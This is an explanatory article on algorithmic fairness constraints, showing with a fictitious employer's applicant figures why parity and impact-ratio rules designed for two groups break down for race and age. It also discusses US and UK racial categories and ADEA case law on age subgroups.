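# Fairness constraints for protected attributes with many groups: why rules built for two groups do not carry over to race, age and religion

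## What a two-group fairness constraint takes for granted

Algorithmic fairness is the part of machine learning and statistics that studies whether automated decisions treat groups of people alike. Its standard tool is the fairness constraint, an equation or inequality that a decision system must satisfy while doing its main task, such as picking out good job applicants or reliable borrowers. The groups come from a protected attribute, a characteristic such as sex, race, age or religion on which the law forbids discrimination. A group is all the people in the data who share one value of that attribute.

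Researchers designed many fairness constraints with two groups in mind, usually women and men. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) gave one of the field's standard definitions for any attribute but focused mostly on the two-valued case, which in their view holds "the main conceptual and technical challenges". In *Fairness Constraints*, Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2017) compared their method with seven earlier ones and noted that five could not handle an attribute with more than two values. The focus on two groups continues in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026), which leaves the general case to an appendix.

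A fairness constraint written for two groups relies on several assumptions that never had to be stated, because they hold automatically when there are only two groups. Most people who need a constraint for sex will eventually need one for race, age or religion, and the obvious approach is to add groups to the same constraint. *Fairness Research For Machine Learning Should Integrate Societal Considerations* (Bian and You, 2025) lists twenty fairness measures, nine of them with a two-valued definition, and marks all nine as open to extension. They can be extended, but the assumptions behind the two-group versions may not hold once groups are added.

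### An employer with 10,000 applicants

Suppose an employer screens 10,000 people and selects 2,870 of them for interview. (The employer and all its figures are fictitious.) Half the applicants are women and half are men. The employer selects 1,350 of the 5,000 women, or 27%, and 1,520 of the 5,000 men, or 30.4%. By race, the same applicants divide like this:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
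|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 6,000 | 1,800 | 30% | 0.88 |
| Hispanic | 1,800 | 468 | 26% | 0.76 |
| Black | 1,300 | 312 | 24% | 0.71 |
| Asian | 700 | 238 | 34% | 1.00 |
| Two or more races | 150 | 42 | 28% | 0.82 |
| Native American | 50 | 10 | 20% | 0.59 |

The selection rate is the share of a group that receives the favourable decision. Write A for the protected attribute and Ŷ for the decision, with Ŷ = 1 when the employer selects someone. The selection rate of group a is then

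r(a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a)

which reads: the probability of selection, given membership of group a.

**Demographic parity** is the requirement that all groups have the same selection rate:

r(a) = r(b) for all groups a and b

In other words, knowing an applicant's group does not help predict whether they will be selected. If the employer still wanted 2,870 interviews, it would have to invite 1,435 women and 1,435 men. An auditor can check the requirement without knowing who would have done the job well, because it involves only decisions and group membership. *Fairness Meets Privacy* (2025) points out this advantage and uses it.

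Its weakness follows from the same fact. An employer could choose carefully among the men and at random among the women, and the rates would still match. Hardt and colleagues make this objection, which they credit to earlier work by Cynthia Dwork and others. They add that the pattern can arise without ill will when there is little training data for one of the groups. This is unlikely to be a problem with 5,000 women, but it might well be with 50 Native American applicants.

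**Equalized odds**, the definition that Hardt and colleagues proposed instead, brings in the truth about each applicant. Let Y = 1 for applicants who really are suitable and Y = 0 for those who are not. The requirement is

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b, Y = y) for all groups a and b, and for both y = 1 and y = 0

For y = 1 this equates the true positive rates, the share of suitable people whom the employer selects. For y = 0 it equates the false positive rates, the share of unsuitable people whom the employer selects. An employer that selects 60% of suitable men and 10% of unsuitable men must select the same percentages of suitable and unsuitable women. The overall selection rates can still differ. If 40% of the men and 30% of the women were suitable, the employer would select 30% of the men and 25% of the women. A perfect predictor always satisfies equalized odds, but it violates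 demographic parity whenever the share of suitable people differs between groups. Applying equalized odds requires knowing Y, and an employer mostly learns how people perform only after hiring them.

**The impact ratio** compares selection rates by division. In US employment practice the reference group, the group against which the others are compared, is the one with the highest rate:

IR(a) = r(a) / (highest selection rate of any group)

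For women the ratio is 27 / 30.4, or 0.89. The four-fifths rule is the US rule of thumb that a ratio below 0.8 is evidence of adverse impact. Demographic parity is stricter and requires a ratio of 1. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) quotes the regulation behind the four-fifths rule. The regulation refers to "any race, sex, or ethnic group", so its drafters had more than two groups in mind from the start.

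Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics*, the guide to an open-source toolkit for measuring fairness, warns that a ratio below 0.8 does not alone prove discrimination and that the threshold has no validity outside US employment law. Its standing is uncertain even there, because in October 2026 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency responsible, had a proposal before the White House to rescind its decades-old hiring guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

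### What two groups give for free

Between women and men there is one gap, and it is 3.4 percentage points. The largest gap between any two groups is 3.4 points, and so is the average gap. Each group's distance from the overall rate of 28.7% is 1.7 points, which is the same gap cut in half because the groups are equal in size. Anyone who shrinks one of these numbers shrinks them all, so it scarcely matters which of them goes into the constraint. (Ratios are a partial exception. A gap of 3.4 points between 5% and 8.4% would give a ratio of 0.60, not 0.89, so differences and ratios can already disagree with two groups.)

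Race has more than two groups, so there is a gap for each pair of them. Fairlearn reports the highest rate minus the lowest, which here is the 14-point gap between Asian and Native American applicants. If the employer selected two more Native American applicants, that group's rate would rise from 20% to 24% and the largest gap would fall to 10 points, with every other group's rate unchanged. The average gap over all pairs would fall from 6 points to 4.7. But the average distance from the overall rate, with each group weighted by its size, would fall only from 2.30 points to 2.28. The choice of summary measure, a single number computed from the rates of all groups, therefore matters once there are more than two groups.

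Two groups also settle the question of whom to compare with whom. For women the comparison is men, and "men", "everyone who is not a woman" and "the group with the higher rate" all pick out the same 5,000 people. Zafar and colleagues could write the four-fifths rule as a comparison between people who have a given attribute value and people who lack it, and for sex this is the same thing as the regulation's comparison with the highest rate. For race it isn't. Here is the impact ratio of Black applicants under three comparisons that would coincide if there were only two groups:

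| Black applicants (24%) compared with | Rate of the comparison group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| The group with the highest rate (Asian) | 34% | 0.71 |
| The largest group (White) | 30% | 0.80 |
| Everyone who is not Black | 29.4% | 0.82 |

Black applicants fall below the threshold only when their rate is compared with the highest rate. In that comparison, the rate for 700 Asian applicants, 7% of the pool, becomes the standard for everybody else.

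The early theory relied most openly on the groups being large. Two groups, two decisions and two true outcomes give eight combinations, and Hardt and colleagues observe that when the groups are reasonably balanced, a sample gives very accurate estimates of all eight frequencies. They therefore treat the frequencies as known and ignore sampling error. This is sensible for 5,000 women and 5,000 men, but six races give 24 combinations, and the frequencies of four of them must be estimated from just 50 Native American applicants.

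Zafar and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained a classifier under a fairness constraint for race on the Adult dataset, a standard collection of income records for 45,222 people. The selection rates of the racial groups became nearly equal, except for the group labeled "Other", which makes up 0.8% of the data, or roughly 360 people. The researchers attributed the failure to the group's small size, which kept them from accurately estimating the quantity the constraint was meant to control. Native American applicants make up an even smaller share of the employer's pool, 0.5%, and number far fewer than 360.

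Finally, people seldom dispute the categories of sex in a dataset. The exception is people whose records show neither female nor male, and including them makes sex a many-group attribute. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) uses gender with three values, including non-binary, in its worked example. With race, uncertainty about categories is widespread. An applicant with one Black and one White parent might belong in any of three rows of the employer's table, depending on how the form worded the question, and the answer slightly changes every rate in those rows.

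### Fifteen pairs, five constraints

With k groups there are k(k − 1)/2 pairs to compare, so six groups make 15 pairs. Only k − 1 of the resulting equations are independent, because equality is transitive. If Black and White applicants have the same selection rate, and Asian and White applicants do too, then Black and Asian applicants must also have the same rate. With six groups, the employer can therefore choose one as the reference and require the other five to match its selection rate.

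In *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024) write demographic parity this way. Agarwal and colleagues instead set every group's rate equal to the overall rate, which gives k equations. One of them is redundant because the overall rate is a weighted average of the group rates, so if five of six groups have rates equal to the average, the sixth must too. Equalized odds doubles the number of equations, since it needs one set for suitable applicants and another for unsuitable ones.

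When the employer allows some tolerance, each equation becomes two inequalities, an upper and a lower limit on the difference. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* compares each group with a common reference group, which gives 2(k − 1) inequalities for demographic parity and 4(k − 1) for equalized odds.

| Groups | Pairs | Equations, demographic parity | Equations, equalized odds | Inequalities, demographic parity | Inequalities, equalized odds |
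|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (women, men) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 (with non-binary) | 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 6 (race) | 15 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 12 (race by two sexes) | 66 | 11 | 22 | 22 | 44 |

The number of pairs of groups grows roughly with the square of the number of groups, while the number of constraints grows linearly. Twenty or even forty-four inequalities are not many for an optimisation program, so moving from sex to race would be easy if the number of constraints were the only problem.

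### Exact and approximate equality

Exact equality extends to any number of groups. If all six groups have the same selection rate, then every pairwise gap is zero, every impact ratio is 1, and the choice of reference group makes no difference. In *Fairness in Multi-Class Multi-Group Classification Problems via Contextual Coherent Risk Measures*, Dentcheva and Tian (2026) state equalized odds for any number of groups and possible decisions as the condition that, given a person's true label, the group adds no information about the prediction.

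Hardly anyone achieves exact equality, though, and with small groups it can be mathematically impossible. To bring every race to the overall rate of 28.7%, the employer would have to select 14.35 of the 50 Native American applicants. The closest it can get is 14 (28%) or 15 (30%). For the women and men in the same pool, the required numbers are whole. Even if they weren't, selecting one person more or fewer from a group of 5,000 would change its rate by only 0.02 percentage points. The same rounding problem arises when committees or clusters must match a required mix of groups.

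A more general reason to settle for approximate equality is that the rates come from a sample. A classifier that equalizes rates perfectly in the training data will not do so exactly in the population, so Agarwal and colleagues add a little slack to each of their constraints. Noisy labels and under-represented groups make this problem worse and, as Dentcheva and Tian note, can make a system's compliance with its constraints unstable.

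The other reason to allow some disparity is that removing it can reduce accuracy. Zeng and colleagues define a relaxed requirement in which no disparity may exceed a chosen limit δ. They show that for a broad class of measures, including demographic parity, the lowest achievable error is a convex function of δ. This means that each further point off the limit loses at least as much accuracy as the point before it, so a practitioner may reasonably stop short of zero.

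Once a constraint allows some tolerance, different ways of writing it are no longer equivalent. Suppose the employer lets each group's selection rate differ from the White rate of 30% by up to six points. Hispanic, Black and Asian applicants and those of two or more races pass, and only Native American applicants fail. But the Asian and Black rates are ten points apart. Matching five groups exactly to a reference group makes all fifteen pairs equal, but keeping them within six points of it doesn't keep every pair within six points. If the employer makes Asian applicants the reference group with the same tolerance, three groups fail instead of one: Hispanic, Black and Native American. To keep every pair within six points, the employer would have to limit all fifteen gaps directly or cut the tolerance around the reference group to three points, which is stricter than necessary. These problems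 don't arise with women and men, because there is only one gap to limit.

Estimation error causes an additional problem when there are more than two groups. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* extends its results to many groups by replacing the single difference with the largest difference between any two groups. The pair with the largest gap in the observed data may not be the pair with the largest true gap, and the extended theorem has to allow for this mismatch. An employer could focus on Native American and Asian applicants, whose observed rates are furthest apart, while the largest true gap is between two other groups. If the only groups are women and men, the observed gap may still be too large or too small, but the employer can't focus on the wrong pair because there is only one.

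## Choosing the groups for race and ethnicity

The calculations so far used the six groups in the employer's race table as given. American employers usually take such groups from Statistical Policy Directive 15, a standard from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that coordinates federal statistics. OMB wrote the directive in 1977, largely because federal agencies had new civil rights laws to enforce, and revised it in 1997 and 2024. In the notice of the 2024 revision, OMB (2024) calls the categories sociopolitical constructs and says it is not trying to define race biologically or genetically.

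### From four races to seven categories

The 1977 version, as the Congressional Research Service describes it, had four races: American Indian or Alaskan Native, Asian or Pacific Islander, Black, and White. A separate item recorded whether a person was of Hispanic origin. People of mixed background went into the category that best matched how their community saw them. Everyone therefore had exactly one race, as the formula r(a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) assumes.

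The 1997 revision dropped that assumption. According to a summary by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), OMB separated Pacific Islanders from Asians, let people choose more than one race, and preferred separate questions on Hispanic ethnicity and race. Many Hispanic people found no race option that fitted them. OMB reports that in the 2020 census, 43.5% of Hispanic people (over 23 million) either gave no race or were classified as "Some Other Race" alone. A fairness constraint applied to the race column of such data would have no usable group for these people.

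The 2024 revision replaces the two questions with one about "race and/or ethnicity". The new question has seven minimum categories: American Indian or Alaska Native, Asian, Black or African American, Hispanic or Latino, Middle Eastern or North African, Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander, and White. People can tick as many as apply, and a single tick counts as a complete answer. Agencies must also collect more detailed data, such as nationalities within the Asian category, unless they obtain an exemption.

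The main evidence for the change was a 2015 Census Bureau test covering 1.2 million housing units. The combined question reduced confusion, and far fewer Hispanic people chose "Some Other Race". Small differences in wording also matter. A working group of federal staff had recommended adding the reminder "Note, you may report more than one group", but OMB left it out because further testing showed that the reminder substantially reduced the number of people who ticked more than one group.

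The new Middle Eastern or North African category takes people out of the White category, and its boundary is uncertain. Some members of the public wanted it to name Armenians, Somalis and Sudanese, but in the 2015 test most people who identified with those groups didn't choose the category when it was offered. Meguerditchian (2026), in *How Many People in the U.S. Are Middle Eastern or North African?*, estimates the 2024 population at 3.1 to 5.2 million, depending on how one counts ancestry, race and language.

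### Which categories apply in late 2026

The 2024 revision is in force but under review. It has applied to new federal data collections since March 28, 2024, and existing collections originally had until March 28, 2029 to comply. In September 2025, OMB (2025) confirmed that the revised standards "continue to be in effect" but extended the deadline for existing collections to September 28, 2029, according to DCI Consulting's *Deadline for Federal Agencies to Adopt Changes to Race Categories Extended*. Agencies' plans for making the change were originally due in September 2025. After two extensions, the second from OMB (2026), they are now due in March 2027.

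The review could still undo the revision. Mark Calabria, the US chief statistician, gave the first public confirmation that Trump administration officials were considering not using the new categories, and said that the delay gave agencies more time "while we review" (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2025). *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* (Wang, 2026) reports a proposal that would go further and remove all questions about race from the census.

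Employers' workforce reports still use the older categories. Greene (2026) explains in *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers* that companies with at least 100 employees have had to file a form called the EEO-1 every year since 1966, showing their workers by sex, race and job category. The EEOC's (2020) description of the form's data lists seven groups: the categories of the 2024 standard without the Middle Eastern or North African one, plus a group for people of two or more races. The fictitious employer's table has the same rows except for Native Hawaiian or Other Pacific Islander, because nobody from that group applied. A group with no applicants has a selection rate of zero divided by zero, so the employer can't include it in a constraint.

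The EEOC's *2024 EEO-1 Component 1 Instruction Booklet* tells employers to count each employee in only one racial or ethnic group. Employees should preferably identify themselves, but if they decline, the employer may use its records or an observer's judgement. The booklet adds that the categories do not determine whom the law protects. If an employer rejects an Iranian American because of her origin, she can sue whether or not the form lists her group.

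In July 2026 the EEOC (2026) proposed to abolish the EEO-1 and five similar reports, arguing among other things that the categories are largely arbitrary. Its strongest evidence is the form's history. People with origins in Southeast Asia belonged to none of the four minority groups on the first form, counted as White in 1973 and 1974 instructions for related reports, and became "Asian or Pacific Islander" in 1978. Employers originally had to judge race by eye, and the EEOC discouraged them from asking. In 2005 it made self-identification the preferred method. The public could comment on the proposal until August 24, 2026, and the reporting requirement stays in the regulations until the agency issues a final rule. Even then, the EEOC could still demand an employer's records when investigating a complaint, so employers would still have reason to know their selection rates by race.

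### Moving people between groups

Suppose the employer adopts the 2024 question and finds that 300 of its 6,000 White applicants now tick only Middle Eastern or North African. It had selected 66 of them, or 22%. The selection rate for the remaining 5,700 White applicants is 30.4%, up from 30% for the original 6,000. Asian applicants are still the reference group, with a selection rate of 34%, so the new group's impact ratio is 0.65, well below the four-fifths threshold. The employer's old table did not show this disparity, although the selection decisions are the same.

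A constraint under the old categories would not have prevented this. Demographic parity for White applicants fixes only the average rate across all 6,000 of them, so a low rate for 300 can be offset by a slightly higher rate for the rest. The employer also cannot retrain its system with the extra group right away, because its past applicants could not tick the new box. It must ask them again, infer their answers, or wait until it has enough new applicants.

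Splitting a group can also change the standard for everyone else. The EEOC objects that broad categories allow comparisons between Asian and White people but not between, for example, Koreans and Indians. Suppose the employer's 700 Asian applicants include 400 Indians, of whom it selected 160 (40%), and 300 Koreans, of whom it selected 78 (26%). The combined rate of 34% does not show this 14-point gap, which is as large as the largest in the original table.

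If the employer reports the two groups separately, Indian applicants become the reference group. The impact ratio for White applicants drops from 0.88 to 0.75, and every group except Indian applicants now falls below 0.8. The objection is a good argument against relying on broad categories alone, but finer categories can have small samples, which make estimates less precise and increase the risk to privacy. OMB chose the largest nationalities for its detailed categories for these reasons.

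### When one person belongs to several groups

When people can give multiple answers, the protected attribute A is a set of ticked boxes rather than a single value. Seven boxes allow 2⁷ − 1 = 127 combinations, and the employer has to decide how to group these before it can compute any rates.

The EEO-1 puts each person in one group. Anyone who identifies as Hispanic counts as Hispanic, whatever their race, and anyone else with more than one race goes into "two or more races". The arithmetic of the two-group constraint therefore still works, but people in the last group have little in common except that they reported more than one race. Members of the public raised this concern with OMB, which now requires agencies to treat all seven categories alike within a table. The EEO-1 could hardly comply and keep its special rule for Hispanic employees.

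OMB's 2000 guidance on civil rights monitoring assigned people who were White and one minority race to the minority race. OMB's 2024 notice rescinded that guidance.

The employer could also count people in every category they tick. Imagine that, of its 150 applicants of two or more races, 70 are Native American and White, and 80 are Black and White. The employer selected 22 of the 70 and 20 of the 80. Here are its rates under the two methods:

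| Group | One group per person | Every category ticked |
|---|---|---|
| White | 1,800 of 6,000 (30.0%) | 1,842 of 6,150 (30.0%) |
| Hispanic | 468 of 1,800 (26.0%) | 468 of 1,800 (26.0%) |
| Black | 312 of 1,300 (24.0%) | 332 of 1,380 (24.1%) |
| Asian | 238 of 700 (34.0%) | 238 of 700 (34.0%) |
| Native American | 10 of 50 (20.0%) | 32 of 120 (26.7%) |
| Two or more races | 42 of 150 (28.0%) | no separate group |

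The Native American impact ratio rises from 0.59 to 0.78, and Black applicants become the group with the lowest rate. Results for the larger groups barely change. An employer who wanted a favourable result could close most of the gap to the four-fifths threshold just by choosing the second method.

Some of the mathematics also fails when groups overlap. If each applicant belonged to only one group, the employer could constrain four of the five groups, and the fifth would automatically match the overall rate when the others did. In the right-hand column, the groups add up to 10,150 people because 150 people are counted twice, so the fifth group may not match even if the other four do. The White and Native American groups share 70 applicants, so a statistical test that assumes two separate samples gives the wrong answer when comparing them.

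Parity across overlapping categories can also leave disparities within a category. The employer could raise the rate for all 120 people who ticked Native American to about the overall rate of 28.7% while the rate for the 50 who ticked nothing else remained at 20%. Requiring parity for every combination of boxes would prevent this and also guarantee parity for each category, because a category's rate is a weighted average of the rates of the combinations that include it. But many of the 127 combinations would contain only a few people or none.

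### Comparing one year with the next

A constraint often comes with a target, such as halving the largest gap within three years. If the employer changes the groups on its form in the second year, part of any change in the gap comes from the new form. In the example above, the White selection rate rises by 0.4 points and a new group appears with a selection rate of 22%, without any change in hiring.

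Statisticians use a procedure called bridging to convert answers from one version of a standard to another. The employer can easily recover a close approximation of its old table by putting people who tick only Middle Eastern or North African back into the White group. But the combined form can lose other information. Under the two-question format, a Black Dominican applicant might have answered "Hispanic" to one question and "Black" to the other. On the combined form, the same person might tick only Hispanic, and the new data would not show how they would have answered before.

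How often this happens is uncertain. The 2015 test found no significant difference between the formats in estimates of the Afro-Latino population. But in later interviews that OMB describes, about half of the Afro-Latino participants chose only Hispanic or Latino on the combined question, although they had selected both categories when they were recruited. The test is stronger evidence about national totals because it was larger, while the interviews show that individuals can switch groups. An employer that needs a reliable trend could ask one year's applicants both versions of the question and publish its rates under each.

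### Europe and the United Kingdom

The European Union's Racial Equality Directive of 2000, by contrast, prohibits discrimination on grounds of racial or ethnic origin without listing any groups, and its preamble rejects theories that separate human races exist. Under the directive, indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral practice puts people of a given racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage compared with others and has no adequate justification. The preamble allows countries to accept statistical evidence of indirect discrimination, but the directive does not require anyone to collect it.

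Several EU member states do not collect official statistics on race or ethnicity. In 2007, France's Constitutional Council ruled that studies of diversity and discrimination may use objective data but may not be based on ethnic origin or race. German official statistics record migration history and citizenship instead of ethnicity. A company that wanted to apply a fairness constraint by race or ethnicity in either country would usually lack the necessary data, and would also have to follow the data protection rules covered in the next section.

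Country of birth is a poor substitute for race or ethnicity. It misses the grandchildren of immigrants, who may face discrimination because of their names or appearance, and it counts a French diplomat's child born in Dakar as Senegalese. The EU's Court of Justice also held in *Jyske Finans* (2017) that country of birth alone does not establish ethnic origin. The case concerned a Danish lender that demanded extra identification from a customer born in Bosnia.

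The United Kingdom has official categories, but they differ from the American ones. The 2021 census of England and Wales offered 19 ethnic groups under five headings: Asian, Black, Mixed, White and Other. People chose one group. For those of mixed background there were named options such as "White and Black Caribbean", so each person still had a single group, though only for the combinations that the census listed. The same four people would appear in the two countries' data like this:

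| Person | US, EEO-1 | US, 2024 standard | England and Wales, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lebanese parents | White | Middle Eastern or North African | Arab, under Other |
| Indian parents | Asian | Asian | Indian, under Asian |
| Mexican parents | Hispanic | Hispanic or Latino | No specific group |
| One White and one Black Caribbean parent | Two or more races | White and Black | White and Black Caribbean, under Mixed |

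A company that operates in both countries therefore can't use one set of groups and expect its results to match official figures in each. British categories have also changed over time. The 2011 census moved the Chinese group from the Other heading to the Asian one and added an Arab group, so British figures for "Asian" from before and after that change aren't directly comparable.

### How fairness research has used race

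Researchers often use the categories already in their dataset. The Adult dataset, on which Zafar and colleagues tested their race constraint, contains income records from 1994 and follows the 1977 standard. It combines Asians and Pacific Islanders, and has no Hispanic group because Hispanic origin was a separate question that the dataset omits. A classifier that satisfies demographic parity for race on Adult could therefore treat Hispanic people much worse than others.

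*An Empirical Analysis of Racial Categories in the Algorithmic Fairness Literature* (Abdu, Pasquetto and Jacobs, 2023) examined 60 papers from the first three years (2018 to 2020) of FAccT, the field's main conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. Few of the papers explicitly described how they had chosen their racial categories, and even fewer justified the choice. Some used inconsistent ideas of race within a single analysis. The categories often resembled legal ones, but the researchers found that the values of academic computer science had just as much influence. The sample covers one conference and ends in 2020, so it can't show whether practice has improved since.

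Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2020) make a more basic criticism in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*. They argue that fairness methods treat race as a fixed attribute of a person, when it is a product of institutions and of relations between groups. They also argue that turning races into mathematically comparable values hides the hierarchy among them. The equations do ignore this hierarchy. If the employer swapped the selection rates of its Black and White applicants, the largest gap between groups would still be 14 points, even though one disparity adds to a long history of exclusion and the other runs against it.

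In *Racial Categories in Machine Learning*, Benthall and Haynes (2019) draw on the history of racial classification in the United States, which they describe as a system of unequal statuses with White at the top and Black stigmatised. They argue that designers face a dilemma, because ignoring race leaves racial inequality unmeasured, while using racial categories helps to entrench them. They propose using unsupervised learning, which finds patterns without labels, to detect social segregation in the data, then applying fairness constraints to the segregated groups it finds.

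The usual reply is that nobody can measure discrimination without categories. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Public Health Cost of Eliminating Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026) gives an example from health. In 2023 about 85,000 Black and 520,000 White Americans died of heart disease, but after dividing by population, the death rate was 21% higher for Black Americans. Opponents of the EEOC's proposal make the same case for employment. In *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (Olson and Savage, 2026), former commissioners and civil rights groups say the agency would lose a critical tool for finding patterns of discrimination.

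This reply is convincing against abolishing the data, and it weakens Benthall and Haynes's proposal as a complete substitute. Without racial labels, an employer couldn't check whether the groups its algorithm found were related to race, and it couldn't tell a court how it had treated Black applicants. But the reply doesn't answer Hanna and colleagues, who want researchers to keep using racial categories, with more care. There is also a legal argument for the symmetry they criticise. The EEOC cites *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services*, a 2025 Supreme Court ruling that US employment law gives every individual the same protection, whether they belong to a majority or a minority. An employer might break the law by acting on a constraint that weighted disparities by historical disadvantage, even if that constraint described inequality better.

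Hanna and colleagues recommend that a study measure the dimension of race that matters for its question, such as how people identify themselves or how others see them. A recruiter who discriminates reacts to a name or a face, so perceived race may reveal more about that discrimination than the race an applicant reports. Some commenters on OMB's revision made the same point in defence of data from observers. The case for self-identification is stronger for an automated system that never sees applicants, although names, schools and addresses can still carry racial information.

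*Racial/Ethnic Categories in AI and Algorithmic Fairness* (Mickel, 2024) introduces CIRCSheets, a framework in which developers document which racial categories they chose, why they chose them, and how people came to be in each one. The employer's record would include the wording of its question, the date it added a Middle Eastern or North African group, and its rule for the 150 applicants who ticked two boxes. An auditor could then recompute the Native American impact ratio both ways and get either 0.59 or 0.78.

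## Choosing the groups for age and religion

Official lists of groups exist for race, though people dispute them, but not for age or religion. An employer can usually work out someone's age to the day, but selection rates are calculated for groups, so somebody has to decide where to divide the ages. Religion has no natural order and no fixed set of values, and many employers never record it.

Here are the fictitious employer's 10,000 applicants again, this time by age:

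| Age | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 3,000 | 840 | 28.0% |
| 30–39 | 3,000 | 900 | 30.0% |
| 40–49 | 2,400 | 792 | 33.0% |
| 50–59 | 1,200 | 270 | 22.5% |
| 60 and over | 400 | 68 | 17.0% |

An employer with a working constraint for women and men will be inclined to divide this table into two age groups. In the United States, the natural dividing line is 40, because federal law mentions that age.

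### Age in US employment law

The *Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967* (ADEA) protects people who are 40 or older. Its central prohibitions copy the wording of the 1964 law on race, sex and religion, substituting "age" for those terms. But because of two Supreme Court decisions, the law treats age quite differently from sex.

In *O'Connor v. Consolidated Coin Caterers Corp.* (1996), the company had fired James O'Connor at 56 and replaced him with a 40-year-old. The lower courts threw out his claim because the replacement, at 40, was also in the protected class. A unanimous Supreme Court reversed. The Court reasoned that the statute forbids discrimination because of age and uses the cutoff of 40 only to limit who can complain of it. Replacing a 56-year-old with a 40-year-old is at least as suspicious as replacing a 40-year-old with a 39-year-old. The test is whether the replacement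 is substantially younger than the person replaced.

The other decision, *General Dynamics Land Systems, Inc. v. Cline* (2004), concerned an agreement between a company and a union to end health benefits for future retirees, except for current workers who were at least 50. Workers in their forties, who were old enough for the ADEA to protect them, sued because they had lost the benefits on account of their age. The Court ruled against them, holding that an employer may favour an older employee over a younger one. In a column on the ruling, Michael Dorf (2004) contrasts this with the laws on race and sex, which "cut both ways".

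### Whether workers over 50 have a claim of their own

Both decisions were about deliberate discrimination. A fairness constraint has more to do with disparate impact, in which a neutral-looking practice harms one group more than another and nobody has to prove intent. The Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under the ADEA in 2005, but it did not say which ages to compare. The answer matters a great deal for the employer:

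| Cut point | Rate below | Rate at or above | Older rate ÷ younger rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.0% | 29.0% | 1.04 |
| 40 | 29.0% | 28.3% | 0.97 |
| 50 | 30.1% | 21.1% | 0.70 |
| 60 | 29.2% | 17.0% | 0.58 |

A split at 40 gives a gap of less than one percentage point, which could easily be chance. The high rate for people in their forties hides the low rates for everyone older. (The four-fifths rule does not officially apply to age, but 0.70 and 0.58 would fail it.)

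The Third Circuit considered a pattern of this kind in *Karlo v. Pittsburgh Glass Works, LLC* (2017). In March 2009 the company, which made car glass, dismissed about a hundred salaried employees. It let local managers choose whom to dismiss and gave them no training or written guidelines. Some of the dismissed employees brought a disparate-impact claim on behalf of those aged 50 and over. The company objected that its employees aged 40 and over had fared well as a group.

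The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania and two neighbouring states, let the over-fifties' claim go ahead. It reasoned from *O'Connor* that if the law forbids harm because of age, a comparison that leaves out people in their forties can still reveal such harm. It also relied on *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), in which the Supreme Court held that a state could not excuse a test that disadvantaged Black candidates by pointing to its higher overall promotion rate for them.

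Three other appeals courts had decided the opposite: the Second Circuit in 1989, the Sixth in an unpublished opinion in 1991, and the Eighth in 1999. The Second Circuit feared every plaintiff would draw a group starting at their own age. The Eighth thought employers would have to equalise outcomes across a "virtually infinite number of age subgroups", and would end up making decisions by age to do so.

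The Third Circuit replied that a disparity alone has never been enough for liability. The disparity must be significant, the plaintiffs must identify the practice that caused it, and the employer can defend itself by showing it relied on a reasonable factor other than age. This seems the right reading of the statute, and two of the three contrary rulings came before *O'Connor*. The Eighth Circuit's worry is a better objection to a fairness constraint than to a lawsuit, because a constraint has to name all its groups in advance.

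Still, the number of subgroups is limited. The Third Circuit accepted groups with only a lower age limit, such as "50 and over", but not bands such as 50 to 55. A band helps a plaintiff only if people older than the band did better, which makes it hard to argue that old age was the problem. For ages 40 to 69 in whole years, there are 465 possible bands but only 30 groups of the form "this age and over".

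Thirty comparisons are still enough to produce false alarms. The plaintiffs' expert in *Karlo* tested five age groups at the usual 5% significance level. The company's expert replied that with five tests the threshold should be 1%, and that none of the results would meet it. The trial judge excluded the evidence partly for this reason. The Third Circuit told him to reconsider, because failing to correct for multiple tests may weaken a finding without making it inadmissible.

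Two years later, McAllister's *Subgroup Analysis in Disparate Impact Age Discrimination Cases* (2019) still found the lower courts split. More recent cases raise a question that comes first for anyone screening applicants, which is whether the ADEA's disparate-impact rule covers applicants at all. The full Seventh and Eleventh Circuits have held that it does not. In March 2026 a federal judge in California held that it does, in a suit against Workday, whose software screens applicants for other employers (HR Dive, 2026). In July the judge refused to let Workday appeal immediately (Law360, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.).

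The lead plaintiff in that case represents applicants aged 40 or older, according to Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit*. The case therefore starts by dividing age into two groups. If Workday's customers had selection rates like the fictitious employer's, comparing applicants under 40 with those 40 or older would show almost no difference.

### A constraint with one side

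Demographic parity across the five age bands would set every band's selection rate to 28.7%. The employer would then select 121 more people over 50, which is presumably what it wanted, but also 103 fewer people in their forties and 21 more under 30. *Cline* allows it to move places from people in their forties to people in their fifties and sixties. But a 45-year-old who lost a place to a 25-year-old for the sake of parity would have an ordinary claim of deliberate age discrimination.

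A constraint that follows the ADEA therefore limits the gap in one direction only:

r(age ≥ c) ≥ r(age < c) − δ for every cut point c from 40 upward

Here δ is the tolerance, so older applicants may be at most δ behind younger ones but any amount ahead. With a tolerance of three points, the employer passes the comparison at age 40 but fails those at 50 and 60. In a circuit that rejects subgroup claims, the law would require only the comparison at 40, but an employer that cares about 60-year-old applicants has reason to check the others too.

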